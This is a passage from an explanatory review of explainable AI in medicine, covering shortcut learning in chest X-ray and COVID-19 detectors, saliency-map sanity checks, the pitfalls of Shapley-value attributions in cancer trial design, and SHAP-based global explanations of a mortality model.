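Zech and his co-authors trained another network to name the hospital system from the film alone. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. To see how it did this, they made activation maps, which are heatmaps showing a separate hospital prediction from each square of a 7 by 7 grid laid over the film. The corners were especially influential. On individual films, the maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side.

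Hiding the tokens would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 of the 49 squares, on average. The researchers suspect that it relied on subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images. These maps describe the network that named hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia, so they show which clues the pneumonia detector could have used but not which it used.

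Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the risk either. A third network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency films with inverted colours, so air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

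### COVID-19 detectors and their training data

Early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of the same flaw. Their developers often took all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector to see what it learned. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the next year (Allen School, 2021).

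Their first dataset was built in the usual way, by combining 408 positive films that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites with negative films from the NIH collection. The second looked safer because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films all came from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out films from that dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. Performance also fell by a large amount when a network was trained on the second dataset and tested on the first.

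DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a ready-made network, had the same gap. It also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the journal figures might have shown more obvious disease. These results left shortcuts as the most likely cause.

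To find the shortcuts, the researchers used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images, in this case the COVID-negative training films. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where real signs of the disease appear. They also frequently highlighted the left and right markers and, on the films from journals, the arrows and other annotations. Other bright areas were the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't normally use to judge COVID-19.

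The researchers then used CycleGAN, an image-generation method, to redraw negative films as positive and positive films as negative. One network alters the film until another cannot distinguish it from real films of the opposite class, and a third must turn the altered film back into the original, which discourages needless changes. The redrawn films had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but their markers and the brightness at their borders had also changed. CycleGAN finds differences between two sets of films whether or not a detector relies on them, so DeGrave and his co-authors ran the redrawn films through their detectors, which reliably put them in the new class.

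The most direct evidence came from editing films by hand. The researchers swapped the markers on a positive and a negative film and measured how each film's score changed. The negative film's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive film's fell by 5.63. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much, and only four raised the negative film's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative film up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive films, raised its log-odds by 6.57.

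The explanations were useful here. External validation had shown that something was wrong, but a lower AUC doesn't identify the cause. The heatmaps and redrawn films suggested specific causes, and the edits confirmed them.

### Shortcuts that survive external validation

External validation catches a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a detector can gain accuracy in both by recognising men. Patient position also differed between positive and negative X-rays, and the difference was similar in both datasets. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. The detectors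 lost half of their performance at new hospitals, but the researchers did not measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts, so their conclusion is an informed judgment.

Zech and his co-authors describe a shortcut that could work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. A model that detects tubes could have a high AUC and still miss emergency department patients who haven't been treated yet. External validation needs to include patients at the stage of care where doctors will use the model.

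Developers who know about a shortcut can sometimes train a model to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model whose training penalised any dependence on the direction of the X-ray beam. The model did better than a standard model on films from an outside hospital. The same method can't be used to make a model ignore the source of the films in the usual COVID-19 datasets, because source and diagnosis coincide there and a model that ignored one would have to ignore the other.

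### Why a heatmap shows a place and not a finding

A heatmap colours pixels by their effect on the score, but it doesn't show which property of those pixels had the effect. In the COVID-19 study, the maps highlighted the shoulders on positive films. The network could have been responding to the bones, the brightness of that corner, or the position of the body. The researchers noticed that the shoulders were higher in positive films and guessed that position mattered, but they had to move the shoulders in the images to find out.

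Shortcuts are hardest to spot when the highlighted area is medically sensible. Colour inversion at Mount Sinai affects every part of a film, including the lungs. A network that used inversion as a clue to pneumonia could produce a map centred on the lungs, and a radiologist would have no reason to object. Shortcuts outside the organ of interest are much easier to spot. CHAI describes a brain tumour classifier that labelled an image correctly while the explanation highlighted the patient's eyeball. Developers now often remove eyes and skulls from brain images before training.

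A review for radiologists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), distinguishes a plausible explanation, which matches what a clinician expects, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. A heatmap can be plausible without being faithful, and a clinician can't tell by looking at it. The review reports that heatmaps are the most widely used explanations in radiology, but that the field has no standard way to evaluate them. It warns against choosing the heatmap that fits clinical intuition when two methods highlight different places, because that defeats the purpose of checking the model.

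### The weight-randomisation test

Some heatmaps depend little on the network they are meant to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so randomising them should change its heatmaps. The researchers computed a map for an image, randomised the layer nearest the output, and computed the map again. They continued layer by layer until no learned weights remained, and measured how similar each new map was to the original.

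Two methods passed. The plain gradient maps how sensitive the score is to each pixel, and GradCAM makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the score back to the pixels, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture and needs no training.

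After the researchers randomised the upper layers, Integrated Gradients produced attributions with scrambled signs, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible. The formula implies that a bright object on a black background will show up against a black reference even if the sensitivities are random. Someone who looks only at the picture could therefore mistake the map of a useless network for a real explanation.

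In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant, although the network's accuracy on new digits was no better than chance.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains one prominent object, a correct map and a map from a random network may both outline it, so their similarity doesn't prove that the method is bad. The paper's modified test used pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation picked out the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

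The objection weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation but not the warning about visual inspection. Passing the test also proves little, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the network uses. Researchers still use the test as a minimum check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new design for general image classification and reports that the heatmaps change considerably. The 2018 study used photographs, digits and pictures of clothing, so its results may differ for X-rays.

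### Signals that nobody suspects

The researchers in the COVID-19 study knew what to look for because Zech and his co-authors had already reported on markers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted signals in three sets of images: X-rays of hands, which doctors use to estimate a child's bone age, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and during training it appeared only on images of one class, such as children before puberty.

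This design let the researchers check whether a network depended on the signal. They took images that the network had put in other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the planted class. They called a network reliant if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal. They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for the tag on the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad, in the second column, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

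| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, tagged film, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged film, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant against normal network, untagged film | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

In the first row, all four methods highlight the tag when the network depends on it. In the second row, they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the network ignores it. A bright marker on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to test whether the network depends on the marker, as DeGrave and his co-authors did.

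The third row concerns an examiner who sees only films without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the examiner to the problem. Most of the scores in that row are low, meaning that the two networks' maps differed, so the scores alone don't establish this. But an examiner normally has no second network for comparison, and a map of an untagged film cannot highlight a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure, which applies to every type of explanation, and offers a more optimistic view of whether some of them can reveal unknown signals.

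All four heatmap methods failed to reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures whether a concept defined by example images, such as "hospital tag", raises the score for a class. TCAV found the tag and the stripes and gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it also detected the blur poorly. It can test only concepts that someone has thought to supply.

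In a study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible false signals. Without the warning, the median rating for a network that relied on such signals was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of the most influential training images. The warning changed only the TCAV rating, which fell to 2. The explanations made people more hesitant, but without a warning none led them to reject the faulty network. Because the study used a dog-breed classifier, the result may not hold for clinicians shown heatmaps from biased medical models.

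For visible signals, Adebayo and his co-authors advise computing the heatmap on an image that contains the suspected signal, and for the class it is thought to favour. Other researchers look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large collections of films and flags some for human review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "detectives", networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative films with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset that computer scientists assembled, but none in three collections curated by medical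 professionals. Sharpness is close to the blur that the heatmaps missed, so detectives can help where heatmaps failed, but someone must first think of each property to test.

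## Cancer trial eligibility: why an attribution near zero does not mean no effect

Most people think they can ignore a feature whose attribution is close to zero, so it doesn't prompt testing as the bright heatmap patches did in the X-ray studies. A study of lung cancer trials, published in *Nature* in 2021, relied on this interpretation to judge which patients the trials could have admitted. The study later became an example in a mathematical argument that the interpretation is unsafe.

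### Choosing which criteria to drop

A clinical trial admits only patients who meet its eligibility criteria, such as a minimum platelet count. Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford and the drug company Genentech wanted to know which criteria matter in trials for advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021) reports that eight in ten patients with this cancer did not qualify for drug trials. The team also examined 22 earlier cancer drug trials and found that criteria differed even between trials for the same cancer at the same stage. Zou said that trial designers sometimes copied criteria from previous studies. In The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* (2021), he said that strict thresholds for laboratory values exclude many women and older patients.

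Real trials can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, Zou says in *A conversation with James Zou* (Siranosian, 2022), so nobody can rerun one for every possible set of criteria. The team instead emulated trials on a computer, using the records of 61,094 patients from 280 American clinics. Their program, Trial Pathfinder, selects patients who received the treatments compared in a real trial and who meet a chosen set of criteria. It then calculates the hazard ratio for survival, which is the death rate on the new treatment divided by the death rate on the comparison treatment. A ratio of 0.8 means that patients on the new treatment die at 80% of the rate of patients on the comparison treatment.

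The program then gives each criterion a Shapley value. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), which applies the method to another cancer, describes the calculation. The formula is the one SHAP uses, but entry criteria replace a patient's features, and the hazard ratio among the patients who meet a set of criteria replaces the model's score. A negative Shapley value means applying the criterion lowers the hazard ratio on average, which makes the treatment look better. The original program kept criteria with negative values and dropped the others.

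Several common eligibility criteria, including some laboratory tests, had attributions close to zero. Liu and his co-authors inferred that such criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria, and that dropping criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05.

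### How a value of zero can hide an effect

A Shapley value is an average, and an average can be zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a trial has only two criteria, a normal liver test and good general health, with these invented hazard ratios:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Liver test only | 0.90 |
| General health only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.70 |

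Adding the liver test when there are no other criteria raises the hazard ratio by 0.10, and adding it to the health criterion lowers the ratio by 0.10. The two orders count equally, so the liver test has a Shapley value of zero. The health criterion has a value of −0.10. A designer who follows the rule will drop the liver test and keep the health criterion, which raises the hazard ratio from 0.70 to 0.80. A trial with no criteria also has a ratio of 0.80, so dropping the liver test removes the trial's whole advantage even though the test's Shapley value is zero.

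### The user's question as a test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote the inference from the trial study and ask when an attribution can support such a conclusion. They begin with the user's question, such as whether a patient's score would change if one laboratory result were slightly higher. A doctor who asks this must decide between two descriptions of the model near that patient, one in which the score stays the same as the result moves within a small range and one in which it changes by at least some stated amount. Two other common questions have the same form: whether a model ignores a feature it should ignore, and whether raising a feature would move the score in the direction a person wants.

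This lets the researchers grade any rule for reading attributions the way they would a medical test. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that the user says "the score changes" when it does, and its specificity is the probability that the user says "the score stays the same" when it does. Both figures are guarantees, so each refers to the model on which the rule does worst. A user who ignores the attributions and says "changes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The two figures add up to 100% for any such guesser, however often they say "changes".

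The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up exactly. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, or to LIME, whose coefficients need not be.

It also rests on two assumptions. The reference data must include cases outside the small range around the patient that the question is about, as they nearly always do. The possible models must also be varied enough that knowing how a model behaves near the patient leaves open how it behaves elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that

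$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

No rule for reading the attributions, however clever, can guarantee better results than guessing.

### A curve with one feature

The reason is easiest to see in a model with a single feature, where the SHAP value is just the patient's score minus the average score of the reference cases. Let the feature $x$ be a laboratory result in standardised units, and let the score be $f(x) = 0.8x^2 - x$. The patient has $x = 1$, and half of the reference cases have $x = -0.8$ and half $x = 0.8$. The patient's score is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. The reference cases score 1.312 and −0.288, an average of 0.512. So

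$$\phi = -0.2 - 0.512 = -0.712.$$

Near this patient, the curve has a slope of $1.6 \times 1 - 1 = 0.6$, so raising the laboratory result $x$ raises the score. The negative SHAP bar correctly shows that the patient scores lower than the reference cases, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that a higher result lowers the score.

The second and third models in the table below each differ from the original in one place, but both still give the patient a score of −0.2. The second is flat between $x = 0.9$ and $x = 1.1$ and rejoins the original curve by $x = 0.8$. The third matches the original near the patient but has a much lower score around $x = -0.8$.

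| Model | Score at −0.8 | Score at 0.8 | SHAP value at 1 | Effect of raising x slightly from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 1.312 | −0.288 | −0.712 | Score rises |
| Flat near the patient | 1.312 | −0.288 | −0.712 | No change |
| Changed far from the patient | −0.112 | −0.288 | 0 | Score rises |

The first two models have the same SHAP value, although the score rises in one and stays the same in the other. The first and third behave identically near the patient, but one has a large negative SHAP value and the other has a value of zero. A suitable change at $x = -0.8$ could produce any other SHAP value without affecting the score of this patient or similar patients.

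The proof likewise starts with two models, one whose score is flat near the patient and one whose score changes there. We leave both unchanged near the patient and adjust them elsewhere until their attributions match for every feature, using linearity and completeness to calculate the adjustment. The user then sees the same chart for both models and has to treat them alike. If the user says "changes" with probability $p$ on seeing that chart, the sensitivity is at most $p$ and the specificity at most $1 - p$, so their sum is at most 1.

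This sensitivity to distant parts of the model also makes it easier to mislead people deliberately. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog report of a talk, describes explanation methods that often give very different results after small changes to the model. The speaker saw little value in trying to guarantee good explanations from a company that does not want to reveal its real reasons.

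### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem shows that misleading models exist, but they might be rare. Bilodeau and his co-authors therefore studied a class of simple one-feature models like the curve above, and proved that the SHAP value has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. In our example, if the curve's two coefficients are equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the patient and reference cases stay the same, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs for 28.5% of the curves.

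They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and explained 20 test cases to see whether the attributions showed how the score responded to changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. The plain gradient and LIME did better in some of the comparisons, as expected when the question concerns small changes, because the gradient is the slope at the patient and LIME gives most weight to nearby cases. These networks weren't designed to deceive, so the experiments are better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is. They don't give an error rate for clinical models, which often consist of decision trees and may be smoother or rougher than these networks.

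Switching to the gradient or LIME solves only part of the problem. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that a method that produces a single attribution cannot always both point to a change that would achieve what the user wants and stay stable when the case changes slightly. Suppose a score is acceptable when a feature is below 2 or above 8. A person at 4.9 is closer to 2 and should lower the feature, while a person at 5.1 is closer to 8 and should raise it, so the attribution has to switch abruptly between two almost identical people. Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for methods including SHAP, LIME, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. One remedy they discuss is to report several attributions, which would show both people in this example that they could either lower or raise the feature.

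### Models that escape the theorem

In a linear model, the behaviour near one patient determines the behaviour everywhere, so the second assumption fails and an attribution can reveal the slope if the user knows the reference average. In the linear model from the first section, risk rises by 0.4 percentage points per year of age and the average patient is 60, so a 50-year-old has a SHAP value of −4 points for age. The user can recover the effect of a year by dividing this value by the patient's distance from the average. For a 60-year-old, the SHAP value and the distance are both zero, so the division is impossible. The zero doesn't mean that the model ignores age, because an extra year would raise this patient's risk too.

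The most important reply for the trial study is that a designer can only apply a criterion or leave it out, not adjust it slightly. The Shapley value is built entirely from comparisons between those two options, and with only one criterion it would be exactly the effect of applying it. There is no distant region in which a model could behave strangely, so the theorem does not carry over directly, as Bilodeau and his co-authors acknowledge. The trial study illustrates the inference they criticise, but it does not closely match the conditions under which they prove that inference wrong.

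The remaining problem is the cancellation in the two-criterion example, which can be shown without a theorem. It affects what the trial team can claim about a single criterion more than what they can claim about the relaxed set. The claim that a particular laboratory test has no effect depends on how a Shapley value is interpreted, but the result for the relaxed set doesn't, because the team calculated that set's hazard ratio directly and found that it had gone down. A designer who wants to drop only that test from an existing protocol should calculate the hazard ratio with and without it, keeping the other criteria in place. For a protocol with 18 criteria, doing this for each one takes 18 extra calculations, whereas exact Shapley values require a hazard ratio for each of 262,144 combinations.

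*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already argued that the game behind Shapley values does not match their proposed uses, and advised against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear meaning. Trial entry criteria come close to such a setting if the designer wants to know a criterion's average effect over all possible protocols. Most designers are probably more interested in its effect in their own protocol.

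### The same reading in later trials

Drug companies have continued to use the method. The 2024 study, which Sanofi funded, emulated nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using two databases of American patients. Its researchers also state that a value close to zero suggests no significant effect. They made the method more cautious by repeating the calculation on 1,000 resamples of the patients and by considering a criterion for removal only if it excluded at least 5% of patients. They recommended removing such a criterion when its value was −0.01 or higher.

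The resampling shows how much a Shapley value might vary by chance, but it can't detect cancellation, because an average of opposite effects can be close to zero in every resample. The researchers suggest that assessing groups of criteria together might capture their interplay better. The two databases also led to different recommendations for the same trial. In one, 40% of patients had no recorded score for general health, and the other did not include that score. A more basic weakness is that an emulation can miss the benefit of the treatment, and its attributions are then little help in identifying which criteria protect that benefit. In the real CASTOR trial, the new treatment had a hazard ratio of 0.39 for disease progression or death, but in the emulation with the trial's criteria the ratio was 1.08.

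Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven trial design*, a study from Pfizer, extended the method to asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. The outcome was the rate of flare-ups in patients taking the drug dupilumab, divided by the rate in patients on standard care. The researchers kept only criteria with values below zero, 10 out of 21 for asthma and 9 out of 29 for COPD. They report that the estimates changed by less than 10% from those of the original trials. Their own results for COPD don't fit that description:

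| COPD patients | Number | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 939 | 0.77 (0.60–0.99) |
| Emulation, all 29 criteria | 4,333 | 0.51 (0.24–0.79) |
| Emulation, 9 criteria kept | 118,739 | 0.35 (0.27–0.43) |
| Emulation, no trial criteria | 388,051 | 0.65 (0.63–0.68) |

Removing 20 criteria lowered the estimate from 0.51 to 0.35, so the figures do not support treating those criteria as if they had made no difference. The fall is not surprising, because some of them had positive values, and the interval around 0.51 is wide enough to include 0.35. Some of the apparent improvement may also come from selection, because the researchers chose the nine criteria for making the drug look better in these records, then measured its effect in the same records. Patients from another database would be a fairer test.

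*Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) builds on the lung cancer result. It cites a simulation of lung cancer criteria that found little variation in hazard ratios, and considers other reasons why patients outside trials do worse, such as doctors choosing healthier patients for trials. This argument is sound if it rests on the hazard ratios for different combinations of criteria, but it would be much weaker if it rested on Shapley values near zero, because those could occur even if the hazard ratios varied.

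### Querying the model

Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend choosing a specific question and running the model to answer it. To learn whether a score depends on a laboratory result near the patient's current value, the user draws many values from the range of interest, puts each into the patient's record, and checks how the score changes. They prove how reliable the answer is for a given number of runs. The guarantee can require about 20,000 runs, but an exact SHAP calculation can require even more. With the 11 features of the heart-disease data and 100 reference patients, it takes 2,048 × 100 = 204,800 runs.

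Many clinical questions need far fewer model runs. In the lactate example from the first section, one more run was enough to show that a normal result would lower the score by more than the SHAP value. For the curve in this section, running the model at $x = 1$ and $x = 1.1$ gives scores of −0.2 and −0.132, which shows that the score rises as $x$ increases from 1.

This approach requires access to the model, which an outside auditor of a secret score may not have. Someone must also choose what to test, whereas a SHAP chart covers every feature. The chart is therefore useful for finding features worth testing, as the COVID-19 researchers did with their heatmaps. But an auditor who tests only the features with long bars will never discover that a short one was misleading. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, trying ten values of each takes only 460 runs per patient, so there is little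 reason to leave any out. Changing features one at a time can still miss an effect that appears only when two change together, and it may create patients who could not exist, such as one with severe kidney failure and perfect kidney tests.

### Features that cannot affect the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticise SHAP using a logical definition of explanation. They define an explanation as a set of features that, when held at the patient's values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set must break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise.

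One of their examples has three on-off features. If the first is on, the output equals the second, and if the first is off, the output equals the third. For a case with the first on, the second off and the third on, the output is 0. The first two features guarantee this, so the third is irrelevant. When all eight combinations of features are equally common in the reference data, the exact SHAP values for the three features are −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125, in that order. The third feature gets a positive value because it would matter in cases where the first is off.

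Huang and Marques-Silva show that an irrelevant feature can even rank above a relevant one. Suppose a clinic's model predicts how many follow-up visits a patient will need. Every patient with a simple fracture gets a prediction of one visit. Among patients without a fracture, those under 65 get zero and older ones get four. If the four kinds of patient are equally common in the reference data, the average prediction is 1.5. For a patient under 65 with a fracture, adding the fracture before age lowers the expected prediction from 1.5 to 1, and adding it after age raises it from 0.5 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, so the fracture gets a value of zero, and age gets the entire −0.5 difference between this patient's prediction and the average. Yet age can't change the prediction for anyone with a fracture, while removing the fracture would change this patient's prediction from one visit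 to zero.

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average among the features. These numbers arguably do that correctly, since being under 65 does lower the expected number of visits compared with the whole mixture of patients. But SHAP isn't designed to identify the features that guarantee a prediction, so a clinician who takes the top bar to be the reason for the prediction can still be misled. The logical definition has a different drawback in medicine, because it requires a guarantee over every possible combination of inputs, including combinations that no patient has. It also suits a yes-or-no decision better than a risk score, which almost any feature may shift by a fraction of a point.

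Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the output of the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on models small enough to calculate them. The values essentially never matched, and the two methods almost never ranked the features in the same order. The exact values were calculated as if every combination of inputs were equally likely, but in patient records some combinations are more common than others. The result therefore doesn't show how far SHAP charts in hospitals are from the values they are meant to estimate, but it is still a reason to check the software against exact values where possible.

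### Proposed corrections

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposes a different measure of importance, based on listing all the logical explanations of a prediction. Under this measure, a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The paper acknowledges that the measure will be hard to compute for complex models. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function, which represents what the model does when only some features are known. It argues that earlier alternatives to the usual value function also have critical limitations, and that corrected scores can be used safely.

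In the follow-up example, such a change could set the value of a set of features to 1 if they guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. The fracture guarantees it with or without age, and age alone doesn't, so the fracture gets 1 and age gets 0. Under this rule, an irrelevant feature always gets zero, because adding it to a set never creates a guarantee. A relevant feature always gets more than zero, because adding it creates at least one guarantee and never removes one. A zero then means that the feature is irrelevant, as many readers already assume. But establishing a guarantee means ruling out every exception, and for a large ensemble of trees or a deep network this can take far more computation than averaging scores.

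Even after the zero is corrected, a feature that matters to the model may have no relation to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reviews research on suppressor variables, which carry no information about the outcome by themselves but help a model remove noise from another feature. Suppose a blood marker rises with disease and also with an error in the laboratory's machine. A doctor can't use a separate reading of that error to tell who is ill, but a good model subtracts it from the marker. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the error reading a non-zero attribution. This correctly shows that the model uses the reading, but a researcher who then studied machine error as a sign of the disease would be wasting time.

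## The mortality model: from explanations of single patients to an account of the whole

A hospital or regulator that has to approve a model needs a global explanation, which one patient's chart can't provide but a program can build by combining charts for thousands of people. The strongest example is a model of US mortality that Scott Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and colleagues presented in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). An earlier version of the paper appeared as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019).

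### The survey and the model

The data come from NHANES I, a national health survey that examined Americans in the early 1970s and later recorded who had died. Lundberg and his co-authors used the records of 14,407 people, 4,785 of whom died during follow-up. Each record had 79 features, including age, sex, blood pressure and laboratory results.

They fitted a Cox model, which describes how quickly people die instead of whether they die by a fixed date. It has the form

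$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{f(x)},$$

where $h(t \mid x)$ is the death rate at time $t$ for a person with features $x$, and $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate shared by everyone. In an ordinary Cox model, $f$ is a weighted sum of the features. Here it was a gradient-boosted sum of 6,765 decision trees, far too many to read. The SHAP values divide up $f(x)$, so a bar of 0.7 means that a feature roughly doubles a person's predicted death rate. Charts for everyone in the survey would contain more than 1.1 million SHAP values, which is practical only because TreeSHAP is fast.

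### What the summary and dependence plots revealed

The usual way to combine SHAP values, now routine in clinical papers, is to average their absolute values for each feature and rank the features in a bar chart. For example, *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a study of children with sepsis, presents these averages as its global interpretation, alongside plots for individual children.

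A feature's average absolute SHAP value depends on both the size of its effect and how many people have the feature. Suppose one yes-or-no feature adds 0.1 to $f$ and half the population has it, while another adds 2 but only 1% has it. If the features don't interact, their averages are 0.05 and about 0.04. The first feature ranks higher, although it raises the death rate by only about 10% and the second multiplies the rate by more than seven.

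The summary plot has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each person, placed according to the person's SHAP value and coloured by whether the feature's value is high or low. In the mortality model, some rows, including the one for blood protein, had a dense cluster of dots near zero and a long tail to the right. Blood protein made little difference to most people's predicted risk, but raised it a lot for a few people with unusual values. A bar chart would not have shown this group.

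A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with each person's value for it on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value on the vertical axis. If systolic blood pressure had no interactions with other features, everyone with the same blood pressure would have the same SHAP value for it, and the dots would form a thin line. In the mortality model the dots were spread vertically, and colouring them by age showed that high systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. The effect of sex also varied with age, and the gap between men and women was widest at about 60.

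Lundberg and his co-authors found other uses for large collections of SHAP values. They grouped people whose risks were high for similar reasons, which can reveal subgroups that an average would merge. They also divided a hospital model's prediction errors among its features to see which inputs were making it worse over time. To test this method, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms, and the plot for one room revealed the swap. These substantial benefits don't require SHAP values to be causal effects.

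### How many terms the whole model has

The plots are still a selection from the model. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* connects SHAP to a standard way of writing any model as a sum,

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \sum_{i<j<k} f_{ijk}(x_i,x_j,x_k) + \cdots$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average score, each $f_i$ is the effect of one feature alone, and the later terms are interactions. If the features are independent in the reference data, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is $f_i$ plus half of every pair term that includes the feature, a third of every such triple term, and so on.

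With 79 features there are 3,081 possible pairs, 79,079 triples and about $6 \times 10^{23}$ terms in all, though most will be zero or negligible in any fitted model. A tree with a maximum depth of four can combine at most four features, so limiting depth removes all the larger terms. But that still leaves 1.5 million groups of four, and someone has to search them for the ones that matter. A dependence plot coloured by a second feature can reveal an interaction between two features, but it is little help with one that involves three. The additive model for pneumonia avoided this difficulty because it was restricted to single features and ten pairs, so its plots showed the entire model.

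### Partial dependence

An older kind of plot tries to isolate a feature's effect by changing it for everybody. To draw a partial dependence plot for age, the program sets every person's age to 40, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's scores. It then repeats this for 41, 42 and so on. For feature $j$ and $n$ people, the height of the curve at value $z$ is

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(z,\, x^{(k)}_{-j}\bigr),$$

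where $x^{(k)}_{-j}$ stands for person $k$'s other features.

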